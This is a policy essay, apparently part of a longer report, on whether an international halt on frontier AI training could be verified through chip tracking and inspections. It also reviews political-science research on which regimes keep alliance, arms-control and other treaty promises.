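Finding existing chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It had located the buildings that housed about 15 per cent, but it had looked only for large sites and used only public information, whereas governments could also demand sales records. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could together track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million would be about 300,000 chips, probably spread among many owners. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

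Large data centres are visible from space, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find those that draw more than about 10 megawatts. That is enough power for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far above the draft halt's monitoring threshold of 16. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for a training run, in about three days. Satellites are therefore useful against a huge secret project but cannot enforce the limit by themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on spotting secret buildings.

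Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, install cameras to check that nobody removes them, and compare power use and network traffic with the work the operator has declared. They could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether they get the same result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking a building's design for undeclared rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, and examining suppliers' records, since data centres need a lot of specialised equipment besides chips.

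*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart caution that most of the technical methods still need years of research, but think that physical access to the sites could often replace them.

Small-scale research leaves far fewer traces. A few people testing a better way to train models may need only a handful of chips, and their electricity use would look like any other office's. Tracking researchers under the draft halt could reveal that an expert had left a university or stopped publishing (the clue Flyorov noticed in 1942), but not what that expert was thinking about. Existing models would remain legal and could do some of the work, so fewer people would need to know about it.

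Hidden research would gradually weaken the rest of the system. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, after about six years 16 chips could do work that once required 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computation needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail. If every chip were monitored from the start, nobody would need to search, so the early years of a halt matter a great deal.

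### How far inspections would close the gap

Suppose inspectors had a 50 per cent chance each year of finding a hidden project, whether or not anyone leaked it. The table combines this with the two values of d used earlier. All the inputs are invented.

| Chance of exposure within two years | Open state (20% a year from leaks) | Closed state (5% a year from leaks) |
|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 36% | 10% |
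| Equally good inspections in both (50% a year) | 84% | 77% |
| Good inspections in the open state (50%), poor ones in the closed state (10%) | 84% | 27% |

If inspectors had equal access to both states, inspections would remove most of the difference between them. This seems achievable for large training runs, because chips and power lines work the same way under every government. But the open state regains its advantage if the closed one can limit where inspectors go, which it has good reasons to attempt.

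Coe and Vaynman explain these reasons with a model in which one state could arm and its rival monitors it. Monitoring has to be thorough enough that the first state expects to be caught if it cheats. But inspectors also learn other things, such as where that state's defences are weak, and if they learn too much, the rival may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. The two sides can agree only if some level of access is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to keep the monitored state safe from attack. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, such a level would always exist, however tempting it was to cheat.

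Closed states find this trade-off harder because they have more to hide, often in the same buildings that inspectors need to see. Coe and Vaynman's example is Iraq in the 1990s. Saddam had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, the CIA had placed people on the inspection teams, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he still had something to hide. If a closed state turned inspectors away from a data centre, other governments would struggle to tell whether it was training a forbidden model or protecting its secret police, who might use the same machines to watch dissidents.

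AI makes the problem worse in two ways. Military and civilian projects use the same chips, so inspectors have to look closely to tell what a data centre is doing. In the model, inspectors also need more access when successful cheating would bring a larger advantage, and few advantages would be larger than sole control of a superintelligence.

Democracies resist inspections too. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how weak it was. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile sites and then decided it could not accept them itself. In 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected a draft system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would endanger biodefence and companies' secrets without catching cheats. AI companies would probably make the same complaint about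 inspectors who could see their training methods.

States have sometimes avoided the trade-off by limiting only what they could watch from outside. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s covered battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, while talks on aircraft and armies failed. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They settled that summer for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, and went on testing underground. An AI agreement on the same pattern would cover only the largest data centres, which is much less than a halt needs.

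A more promising approach is to show inspectors only what they need to know. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, a sensor at a missile factory could show whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Oxford report proposes special-purpose verification hardware that could play a similar role in data centres. A complete shutdown is easier to verify than a limit on training, since inspectors can confirm that a machine has no power without learning what it used to compute. But a shutdown would also deprive people of the existing AI services that the draft halt lets them keep.

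None of this would reveal a small team working on better methods, so inspectors would need somebody to tell them. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, and in a democracy they might. A scientist in a closed state would have to trust a promise of protection from the same government that was running the secret project. Other members could offer asylum to such scientists and their families, as Britain took in Pasechnik. They could make the offer without the closed state's permission, but that state could stop its scientists from travelling.

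## Which regimes honour their alliances

Political scientists have mostly used military alliances to test whether states keep their promises. In these alliances, states promise to help each other against an attacker, or at least not to join the other side. Researchers chose them because everyone can see which allies join a war, whereas a government can hide a laboratory. They still disagree about whether democracies are more reliable allies than other states, less reliable, or no different.

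### Counting kept and broken promises

In 1980 Sabrosky, and separately Siverson and King, counted how often states had joined an ally at war. Their figures were so low that it was hard to see why states formed alliances. But all three researchers treated every ally that stayed out as unreliable, even if its treaty didn't require it to fight.

Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, read the treaties and compared each state's conduct with what it had promised. Many alliances covered only a named enemy or region, and some did not require members to fight at all. Italy's alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary, for example, obliged it to help if another power attacked them without provocation. Austria-Hungary started the war of 1914 by attacking Serbia, so Italy could stay neutral without breaking its word. (The next year it joined the other side.)

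Berkemeier and Fuhrmann later applied similar rules to a period ending in 2003. Storm reviewed their data in *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), written for Norway's defence research institute.

| Study | Period | Share of promises kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | 27% |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all alliances | 1816–2003 | 50% |
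| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816–1944 | 61% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1945–2003 | 14% |

The last two rows follow from Storm's figures, which imply that allies kept 36 of 59 promises before 1945 and 6 of 43 afterwards. The United States kept none of its five promises.

The details of the American cases make this less alarming. In 1969 Honduras and El Salvador fought a four-day war. The United States had promised under two regional treaties to defend both countries, so it could not have fought for one without fighting against the other. In the data, this counts as two broken promises.

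Berkemeier and Fuhrmann also count the United States as having broken its promise to its ally Taiwan in 1958, when China shelled and blockaded the Taiwanese-held island of Quemoy. American warships escorted supply convoys most of the way there, the United States gave Taiwan's pilots advanced missiles, and the blockade failed. But Berkemeier and Fuhrmann require an ally to take part in the war, which means contributing at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100 people in battle. The treaty required the United States only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", and it did not clearly cover Quemoy. By contrast, Britain and France count as having honoured their promises to Poland in 1939 because they declared war on Germany two days after the invasion, although they gave the Poles almost no military help and Poland fell in about five weeks.

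Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, made several new estimates to see how much such choices matter. They counted both by alliance and by ally. If someone attacks one member of a ten-member pact and six of the other nine help, counting by ally gives six kept promises and three broken ones, while counting by alliance gives a single result for the whole pact. They estimate that members fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked in wars over two hundred years. They too find lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but the low figure for those large alliances comes from a small number of closely related cases. The drop is therefore weak evidence that modern governments have stopped keeping their promises.

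### Who breaks them

In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) asked why states break about a quarter of their alliance promises. Leaders give something up to form an alliance, so they usually mean to keep their word. Violations should therefore occur mainly when a state loses little by breaking its promise, or when changes since the signing have made the promise less attractive.

The evidence, 143 cases between 1816 and 1944, supported both ideas. Non-democracies broke more promises than democracies, and major powers broke more than minor ones. States were also more likely to break a promise if their power, or the way they made policy, had changed since they signed. In September 1914, for example, Russia agreed with Britain and France that none of them would make a separate peace. The Bolsheviks changed how Russia made policy when they seized power in 1917, and they made a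 separate peace with Germany the following March.

This is the best evidence that democracies are more reliable in war, but it is thin. The findings about regime type, size, power and institutions all rest on about 36 violations (a quarter of 143). Few democracies existed for most of the period. Many of the non-democracies were monarchies, and the comparison does not separate party-based regimes from personalist ones.

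The other findings are less encouraging for a halt than the one about democracies. An ally may no longer need its partner once the balance of power shifts. A halt would depend on two major powers, and their relative power would almost certainly change over thirty years. The rising state might then decide it could win a race it would earlier have lost, and the declining state might see advanced AI as its last chance to catch up.

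### Why democracies might need treaties most

Alliances between democracies last longer, which other researchers had taken as a sign that democracies are better allies. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) doubt this inference in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*. A state's many formal alliances may show that it is unusually dependable, or that other states won't rely on it without a written commitment.

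States sign alliances to make their promises more believable, so states whose unwritten promises are weakest gain most from signing. In an invented example, an autocracy helps a friend in 50 per cent of wars without a treaty and 65 per cent with one, while a democracy helps in 30 per cent without and 60 per cent with. The treaty adds 30 percentage points to the democracy's reliability and only 15 to the autocracy's. The democracy therefore has more reason to sign treaties and keep them in force, though it is slightly less reliable than the autocracy even with a treaty. Gartzke and Gleditsch say that formal commitments leave democracies "most improved".

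They give two reasons why a democracy's informal word might be weak. The first is that governments alternate, and each one wants a foreign policy that benefits its own supporters. A majority can also shift without anyone changing their mind, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Imagine that voters fall into three equal groups with different views of a halt:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
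|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Strict halt | Loose limits | No halt |
| Group B | Loose limits | No halt | Strict halt |
| Group C | No halt | Strict halt | Loose limits |

Group C would rather have no halt, but it ranks loose limits last because it thinks they would require large sacrifices without making anyone safe. Two-thirds of voters prefer a strict halt to loose limits, two-thirds prefer loose limits to no halt, and two-thirds prefer no halt to a strict one. An opposition party can therefore find a majority for replacing any of the three policies. This cannot happen if everyone's views line up on a scale from strict to permissive, as they often do, but when the other groups are close in size, a modest number of voters like those in Group C can be enough to cause it.

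The second reason is that following foreign policy takes time that most voters would rather spend on something else. Organised groups that stand to gain from a commitment do follow it, so they have a large say in what the government promises in peacetime. When a war comes and ordinary people have to pay for it and fight in it, they start following foreign policy too, and they may not want to keep those promises.

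Arguments like these can't settle whether democracies are worse allies overall, since democracies also have features that should make them better allies, such as leaders who answer to voters. Gartzke and Gleditsch therefore looked at whether states intervened in their allies' wars, rather than how long their alliances lasted or how many they had, and found that democracies were less reliable.

This contradicts Leeds's finding, but it is based on whether a state intervened, while Leeds tested whether a state did what its treaty required. Chiba and colleagues found that democracies tend to sign more limited alliances, so a democracy that stays out of a war may have promised less. A test based on intervention can make such a state look unreliable even if it kept its commitments.

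The argument about informal promises can still be right even if the test is wrong, although there are exceptions. For example, the United States has no mutual defence treaty with Israel, yet presidents of both parties have armed it for more than half a century. If Gartzke and Gleditsch are right, a halt should not rely on matching statements by an American president and a Chinese leader, and turning those statements into a treaty would strengthen the American commitment more than the Chinese one.

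### Peaceful neighbourhoods

Democracies' alliances may seem more reliable because of where democracies are rather than how they are governed. Democracies tend to be near other democracies in peaceful parts of the world, where nobody asks them to honour their alliances. Nieman and Gibler (2023) make this argument in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that democracies and autocracies have 100 alliances each, and that 90 of the democracies' alliances are in peaceful regions but only 40 of the autocracies' are. Both kinds of regime keep all their alliances in peaceful regions and break half of those in dangerous ones. Democracies would then break 5 alliances and autocracies 30, even though both would behave identically in the same situation.

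*Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, an earlier version of Gibler and Nieman's work, separates the two effects with a split-population model, which allows that some alliances may face practically no risk of failure. The model estimates which alliances are at risk and, at the same time, what makes those alliances fail. Without this step, an alliance that nobody ever had a reason to break looks as impressive as one whose members were seriously tempted to break it but didn't.

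The published study uses records of how alliances ended between 1920 and 2001. Once Nieman and Gibler accounted for how dangerous a state's surroundings were, democracies were no more reliable than other states. In a 2019 draft, Gibler and Nieman also distinguished alliances meant to deter an enemy from those with other purposes, such as coordinating policy. The deterrent alliances were particularly unreliable, and most of the reliable alliances were in places where members were unlikely to need them.

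These results also raise a question about the study by Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, which covers almost the same years and found no detectable harm to democratic alliances from changes in supporting coalition. New democratic governments may have kept their predecessors' alliances because most of those alliances required little of them.

But it is not obvious that researchers should adjust for how peaceful a region is. If democracies and their alliances helped to make Western Europe peaceful, the adjustment removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure. Way and Weeks made the same objection to earlier research on nuclear weapons. Nieman and Gibler think the cause runs mainly the other way: countries threatened by their neighbours build up their armies and concentrate power, while countries without such threats can become democracies. Both explanations are probably partly true, in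 which case the real difference between regimes is somewhere between zero and what the simpler comparisons show.

A halt would be much more like an alliance in a dangerous region than one in a peaceful region, because its main parties would be military rivals, each strongly tempted to break it from the first day. If Nieman and Gibler are right, a democracy's good record of keeping undemanding promises to friends is weak evidence of how it would behave under a halt.

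### Wars that never happened

Nieman and Gibler cite France's abandonment of Czechoslovakia as evidence that democracies can fail each other. France was allied with Czechoslovakia, but in September 1938 it joined Britain in agreeing that Hitler could take the country's border regions. The Soviet Union, an autocracy, had also promised to defend Czechoslovakia, but only if France did so first, so France's default released it from its promise. The Czechoslovak government gave in without fighting, so a study that looks only at what allies do in wars leaves out this well-known betrayal.

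According to *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, doubts about an ally should make disputes more common but less likely to escalate. If both sides expect the ally to stay out of a war, the enemy is more willing to make threats and the target is more willing to give way. War is more likely when the two sides disagree about what the ally will do, so wars are not a fair sample of the times allies let each other down.

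Studies of whether allies keep their promises also tend to miss the best alliances, because enemies don't attack their members. Storm calculates that wars tested only 19 per cent of the defence pacts in force between 1945 and 2003, down from 53 per cent in the earlier period. Of the United States' 19 pacts, 5 were tested. NATO has invoked its promise of mutual defence once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and about a thousand soldiers from members other than the United States later died in Afghanistan. Storm points out that studies restricted to wars between states exclude those attacks because a terrorist group carried them out.

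This matters for the comparison between regimes because alliances that no war has tested tend to have a larger share of democratic members, who also trade more with one another, according to research by Kuo that Storm cites. Nieman and Gibler would say these alliances go untested because they are in peaceful places. Another explanation is that enemies believe democracies' promises and leave their allies alone. If so, the democratic alliances that do face a war are disproportionately the doubtful ones, and studies of wartime conduct make democracies look worse than they are.

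Both explanations predict the same peaceful record, so counting more wars would do little to separate them. Rivals' private discussions of an alliance might help more. If Soviet planners held back from West Berlin because they expected the Americans to fight, the American promise deterred them even though no war tested it. Researchers can study such cases in archives, one at a time, but the findings are difficult to turn into a percentage.

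### Fighting once and abstaining every year

Most allies in a defence pact never have to act on it, but those that do must take expensive and dangerous action, usually within weeks of an attack. Parties to a halt would have to forgo something profitable every year. A government with a 75 per cent chance of helping when called on may be a good enough ally if it is never called on. Under a halt, every new generation of chips and every alarming report about a rival would give it another occasion to break its promise.

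Inaction also affects a halt differently from an alliance. A legislature that can't agree to send troops breaks the country's promise to its ally, but if it can't agree to repeal a ban on large training runs, the ban stays. Some features that might make democracies poor allies, such as voters who won't pay for foreign wars and politicians who can block each other, could therefore make them better at keeping a halt that a president can't end alone, though slower to tighten it.

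The argument about organised interests, however, applies more strongly to a halt than to an alliance. Gartzke and Gleditsch worry that voters will turn against an alliance when they eventually learn what it requires of them. AI companies would know what a halt would cost them before anyone signed it, and could lobby against it from the start.

Allies also usually share an enemy. An ally that stays out of a war leaves its partner weaker and may have to face the same enemy alone later, so keeping the promise is partly in its own interest. In a halt between the United States and China, each would be the other's main rival, and a government that cheated would hope to gain an advantage over the other. Non-aggression pacts between enemies are a closer comparison. Germany and the Soviet Union signed a ten-year pact in August 1939. Hitler, who could overrule anyone in Germany, broke it after 22 months.

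## Which regimes keep promises to abstain

Governments have made many other promises to abstain, covering currency controls, pollution, nuclear weapons, landmines and nuclear tests. None required giving up anything as valuable as frontier AI might be, but they give researchers far more countries and years to compare than the few wars that have tested alliances.

### Currency controls and the rule of law

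Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can accept Article VIII of its founding treaty, which forbids them to restrict payments for ordinary international business. If a company owes money abroad for imported machinery, for example, its government must let it buy the foreign currency to pay. Governments choose whether to accept the article, but they cannot later withdraw their acceptance. A government whose country runs short of foreign currency has a strong reason to break the promise.

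*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons, 2000) used data on 133 countries between 1967 and 1997 to find out which governments kept this promise. Among those that had accepted Article VIII, democracies were no more likely to comply than other states once Simmons allowed for economic conditions and the quality of their institutions. Countries with a stronger rule of law were much more likely to comply. Simmons measured the rule of law on a six-point scale from a firm that assesses political risk for investors. The firm gives high scores to countries with strong courts, sound political institutions and an orderly way of replacing leaders. A country that scored 5.7 was 45 percentage points less likely to break the promise than one that scored 2.3, if both were otherwise average.

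Democracy and the rule of law overlapped less than one might expect, with a correlation of only 0.27. Britain restricted payments from 1967 to 1971 and Italy from 1975 to 1982, while Saudi Arabia and Qatar had perfect records. (Oil exporters seldom run short of foreign currency, and the IMF may have temporarily approved some of the restrictions that Simmons counted as breaches.)

Elections therefore seem to have made governments neither better nor worse at keeping this promise. Simmons did not compare party-based autocracies with personalist ones, but personalist rulers usually lack strong courts and orderly successions. A ruling party can at least provide orderly successions.

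The finding may not carry over to a halt. The IMF rarely punished anyone, and Simmons thinks governments complied because investors and traders prefer countries that keep their word. Governments with a reputation for respecting contracts at home had the most to lose. Governments were also much more likely to break the promise when their neighbours were breaking it, perhaps because investors could not easily punish a whole region. Under a halt, many investors would make money if a government left, so market pressure would encourage governments to break their promise.

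### Whether signing changed anything

Simmons estimated that, in the same circumstances, a government had an 87 per cent chance of restricting payments if it had not accepted Article VIII and a 69 per cent chance if it had. The promise may explain the difference, but it may also be that governments already less likely to restrict payments were more likely to accept the article.

Suppose 50 governments like open payments and restrict them in 20 per cent of years, while 50 others dislike them and restrict them in 80 per cent. Suppose also that signing a treaty against restrictions changes nobody's behaviour. If 40 of the first group and 10 of the second sign, signatories will restrict payments in 32 per cent of years and non-signatories in 68 per cent. The treaty will appear to have cut restrictions by about half, even though it had no effect.

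Researchers can separate a treaty's effect from a government's existing willingness to comply if they can measure what makes the government willing. Simmons controlled for economic conditions, but nobody can directly measure how firmly a government believes in open markets. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), von Stein modelled the decisions to sign and to restrict together, so that hidden influences on both would not count as effects of the treaty. She found strong signs of such influences and concluded that the legal commitment had little constraining power of its own. The timing also suggests this, since among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent over roughly the four years before signing. The IMF usually urged governments to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

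Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract governments that mean to comply and also hold them to their promise when circumstances change. If a government removes restrictions early because it plans to sign, the treaty is partly responsible for that change too. They paired new signatories with non-signatories that had similar economies, trade policies and past restrictions. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. The estimate is imprecise (the 95 per cent interval runs from about 4 to 43 points), and pairing cannot remove unmeasured differences between countries. But even in the smallest estimates they report, which come from a version of the original model, signing roughly halves the chance that a government brings restrictions back a year after lifting them.

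A halt would depend on this power to constrain more than most treaties do. A government's decision to sign is some evidence about that government, but very little about whoever holds office twenty years later, and the treaty would have to constrain governments that would never have signed it. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, tested Article VIII in a similar situation and found that it constrained governments less after power moved from the right to the left, but still had a significant effect.

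### Easy promises and hard ones

States comply with most of the treaties they sign, and they seldom face punishment when they don't. This does not show that enforcement matters little, because governments choose which treaties to write and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Some scholars have nonetheless concluded that enforcement matters little and that violations come mainly from vague wording or weak administration. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, compare this conclusion to that of a school-board member who finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes at school concerts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that those orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

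Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. By this standard, SALT II, an arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, was shallow. It required fewer launchers but allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol mostly formalized cuts in CFCs that polluters were already prepared to make. If so, its success is weak evidence of whether states would keep a promise that goes against their interests.

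The more a treaty demands, the stronger its punishments must be, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from complying. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. If one cheats on an agreement to lower them, the other raises its tariffs again. The threat of two rounds of higher tariffs is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanently higher tariffs sustains a cut of only about 37 per cent.

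These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but they suggest why sanctions might not be enough to sustain a halt. A halt would be about as deep as a treaty can be, because it would forbid work on which companies and governments are spending enormous sums.

Governments of several kinds stretched or broke the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five powers agreed to limit the size of their warships. The American aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga came to nearly 36,000 tons each, against a limit of 33,000. The United States justified the excess by a clause that allowed extra weight for protection against air and submarine attack. Japan and Fascist Italy each built a cruiser about 20 per cent larger than announced, and Japan often hid its violations. Downs and colleagues cite a historian who found that the United States missed most of these violations and that domestic politics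 kept it from responding effectively to the ones it knew about or suspected. Under a halt on frontier AI, a democracy could likewise fail to act when another party broke the agreement, even if it kept its own promise.

Democracies promise more than autocracies on the environment. *Do Democracies Exhibit Stronger International Environmental Commitment?* (Neumayer, 2002) found that democracies signed and ratified more environmental agreements, protected a larger share of their land and were better at filing the reports required by the treaty on trade in endangered species. *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (Bättig and Bernauer, 2009) covered 185 countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that democracies had made stronger political commitments on climate change, but that the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous.

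A democracy can fall far short of its promise, as Canada did under the Kyoto Protocol. A Liberal government ratified the treaty in 2002 and promised to bring emissions 6 per cent below their 1990 level. Emissions rose instead, and neither that government nor the Conservative one that replaced it in 2006 did enough to reverse this. In December 2011, a year before the target period ended, the Conservatives announced that Canada was leaving the treaty.

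Democracies may also be selective about the kind of promise they make. Chiba and colleagues found that they form alliances with looser terms, and Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, argue that the prospect of audience costs may likewise deter them from legally binding environmental agreements. If the same caution applied to AI, democracies might readily sign a declaration about superintelligence but resist a treaty that sets a numerical limit.

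A government that signed a halt would find it easier to deliver than a climate target. It would have to give orders to a few companies to stop large training runs, whereas cutting emissions means changing how millions of people travel, heat their homes and produce goods. The government therefore could not easily blame failure on a lack of control. Research would be harder to control, because many more people can do it.

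### Who broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Countries that join the NPT without nuclear weapons promise not to build any. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea left the treaty in its first fifty years. No country had managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

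Researchers have found it hard to tell how much of this the treaty caused. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the NPT to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), they tried to account for the selection effect by comparing members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They estimated that a member had a 1.1 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.7 per cent for a non-member.

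CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but notes that governments interested in the bomb have strong reasons to hide it. Two countries can therefore look equally likely to join the treaty when only one is secretly interested. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks suggest that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. The CSIS article also describes how the treaty might restrain a government that regrets its predecessor's decision to join. To build a bomb, that government would probably have to expel the inspectors, alerting powerful countries to its plan while they could still stop it. Inspections could protect an AI halt from a hostile successor in the same way, unless the successor governed a country too powerful for anyone to stop.

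The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has formally found six NPT members in breach of their inspection agreements. The table shows the regime type of the government in power at the time of each breach, using the same definitions as before.

| Country | Finding | What it had hidden or refused | Government at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | A large programme to enrich uranium | Personalist (Saddam Hussein) |
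| Romania | 1992 | A small plutonium experiment in 1985 | Personalist (Nicolae Ceaușescu) |
| North Korea | 1993 | Plutonium work, and access to two sites | Personalist (Kim Il Sung) |
| Libya | 2004 | Centrifuges and other weapons work | Personalist (Muammar Gaddafi) |
| Iran | 2005 and 2025 | Enrichment work and undeclared nuclear material | Clerical, with power shared unevenly under a supreme leader |
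| Syria | 2011 | A reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 | Personalist (Bashar al-Assad) |

No democracy appears in the table, and one man dominated the state in five of the six cases. Most of these rulers also headed a ruling party, but the party could not restrain them. In Romania, the government that replaced Ceaușescu itself revealed the experiment.

The table leaves out some cases that complicate the pattern. South Korea was a democracy when it carried out its laser experiments, and the board criticised it without formally finding it in breach. In 2005 the board treated Egypt, an autocracy and also an American partner, the same way. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of inspections at the agency, has argued that the board should have found both in breach. Taiwan, under one-party rule, worked towards a bomb in the 1970s and 1980s after ratifying the treaty. The United States shut the programme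 down in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist who had been informing the CIA left the country. Personalist rulers still have the worst record, but party-based regimes and democracies do not have a clean one.

For democracies that wanted nuclear weapons, not signing the treaty was also simpler than cheating on it. India and Israel, both democracies at the time, built theirs outside the treaty, and France, which already had the bomb, didn't join until 1992. Democratic members have a good record partly because some democracies that wanted the bomb stayed out. This should give other countries some reassurance, since it suggests that a democracy that signs intends to comply.

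Kaplow (2022), in the chapter *Compliance* of *Signing Away the Bomb*, argues that states join the NPT unsure whether others will comply, then watch what the others do. They become more likely to comply after years with few violations, and more likely to cheat if they see evidence of widespread cheating. For this reason, American governments have sometimes kept quiet about violations they discovered. A halt would start with no record of compliance, and its two most important members would be watching each other. An early violation by either could damage the halt more than several violations damaged the NPT, which has nearly 200 members.

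### Five democracies and the landmine ban

In *Hello, goodbye* (2019), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested explanations for why states leave international organisations, using data on 493 organisations and about 200 withdrawals since 1945. They found that states were more likely to leave when their views had moved away from those of the other members, and when important members had already left. Nationalism at home was not the main cause.

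Events in 2025 fit this pattern. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 forbids its members to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines. Before 2025, more than 160 states had joined and none had left. Russia never joined, and it laid huge numbers of mines after invading Ukraine in 2022. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, saying the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Two weeks later, Finland announced that it planned to leave too.

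| Country | Joined | Vote in parliament to leave | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2005 | 66 to 14 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 107 to 0 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 81 to 1 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 157 to 18 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 413 to 15 | 20 February 2026 |

These five countries have most of the features that should make democracies reliable, including independent courts, a free press and parliaments that had to approve the exit. None of this slowed them much, because almost the whole political class in each country had changed its mind in response to a threat. The opposition largely supported the government, so the result would probably have been the same whoever was in power.

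The states that left the mine ban behaved in one respect as defenders of democracies would predict. They debated the decision in public, gave the required six months' notice and, as far as is known, did not make or lay mines before their exits took effect. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines after joining, so it had almost none left. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay, arguing that the ban was worth preserving.

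Some other members have broken the ban without leaving. Forces loyal to Yemen's longtime ruler, Ali Abdullah Saleh, laid mines near the capital in 2011, and the government admitted it two years later, after he had lost power. Ukraine could not leave quickly while at war, because under the convention a state that is fighting when its notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. In July 2025 it told the other members that it was suspending its membership, although the convention does not allow suspension. This supports Finke's warning that states with too little freedom to leave become more likely to break the terms.

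Russia's absence caused the five exits, and a country outside a halt could have the same effect. Finke suggests that if a non-member gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members, the members might be able to leave even a treaty with no exit clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this in rare cases when circumstances have changed fundamentally since the signing. Members of a halt would have a stronger reason to leave than Finland did. Mines would help Finland defend itself, but it could have fought without them. A country that fell behind in a race to superintelligence might never catch up.

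### Thirty years without nuclear tests

The United States conducted its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992, and China conducted its last in July 1996. Both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature in September 1996, but neither has ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states, including these two, have ratified it, so neither country is fully bound not to test.

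The American halt on nuclear testing began in 1992, when Congress ordered a nine-month pause, allowed a limited number of tests after it, and banned all tests after September 1996 unless another country carried one out. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, which lifted the ban. Since then, American presidents have chosen not to test. The presidency has passed from one party to the other six times since the last test. Even George W. Bush, who opposed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, did not test.

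The American halt on nuclear testing is the best example of a US promise to abstain that survived elections without a ratified treaty, but it was fairly easy to keep. The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests, against China's 45, and it built supercomputers and laser facilities to check its weapons without exploding them. If everybody resumed testing, countries with less data would learn the most. American weapons scientists therefore lost little by stopping, and the United States kept its lead. A halt on AI would offer American companies no such substitute for the work they gave up, because it would aim to prevent progress by any route.

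China had more to gain from further tests, but it too has officially refrained, under Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping. Its rapid nuclear build-up in recent years has made American officials suspicious. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno of the State Department told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020, and had tried to hide such tests by muffling the shock waves. China denied the accusation.

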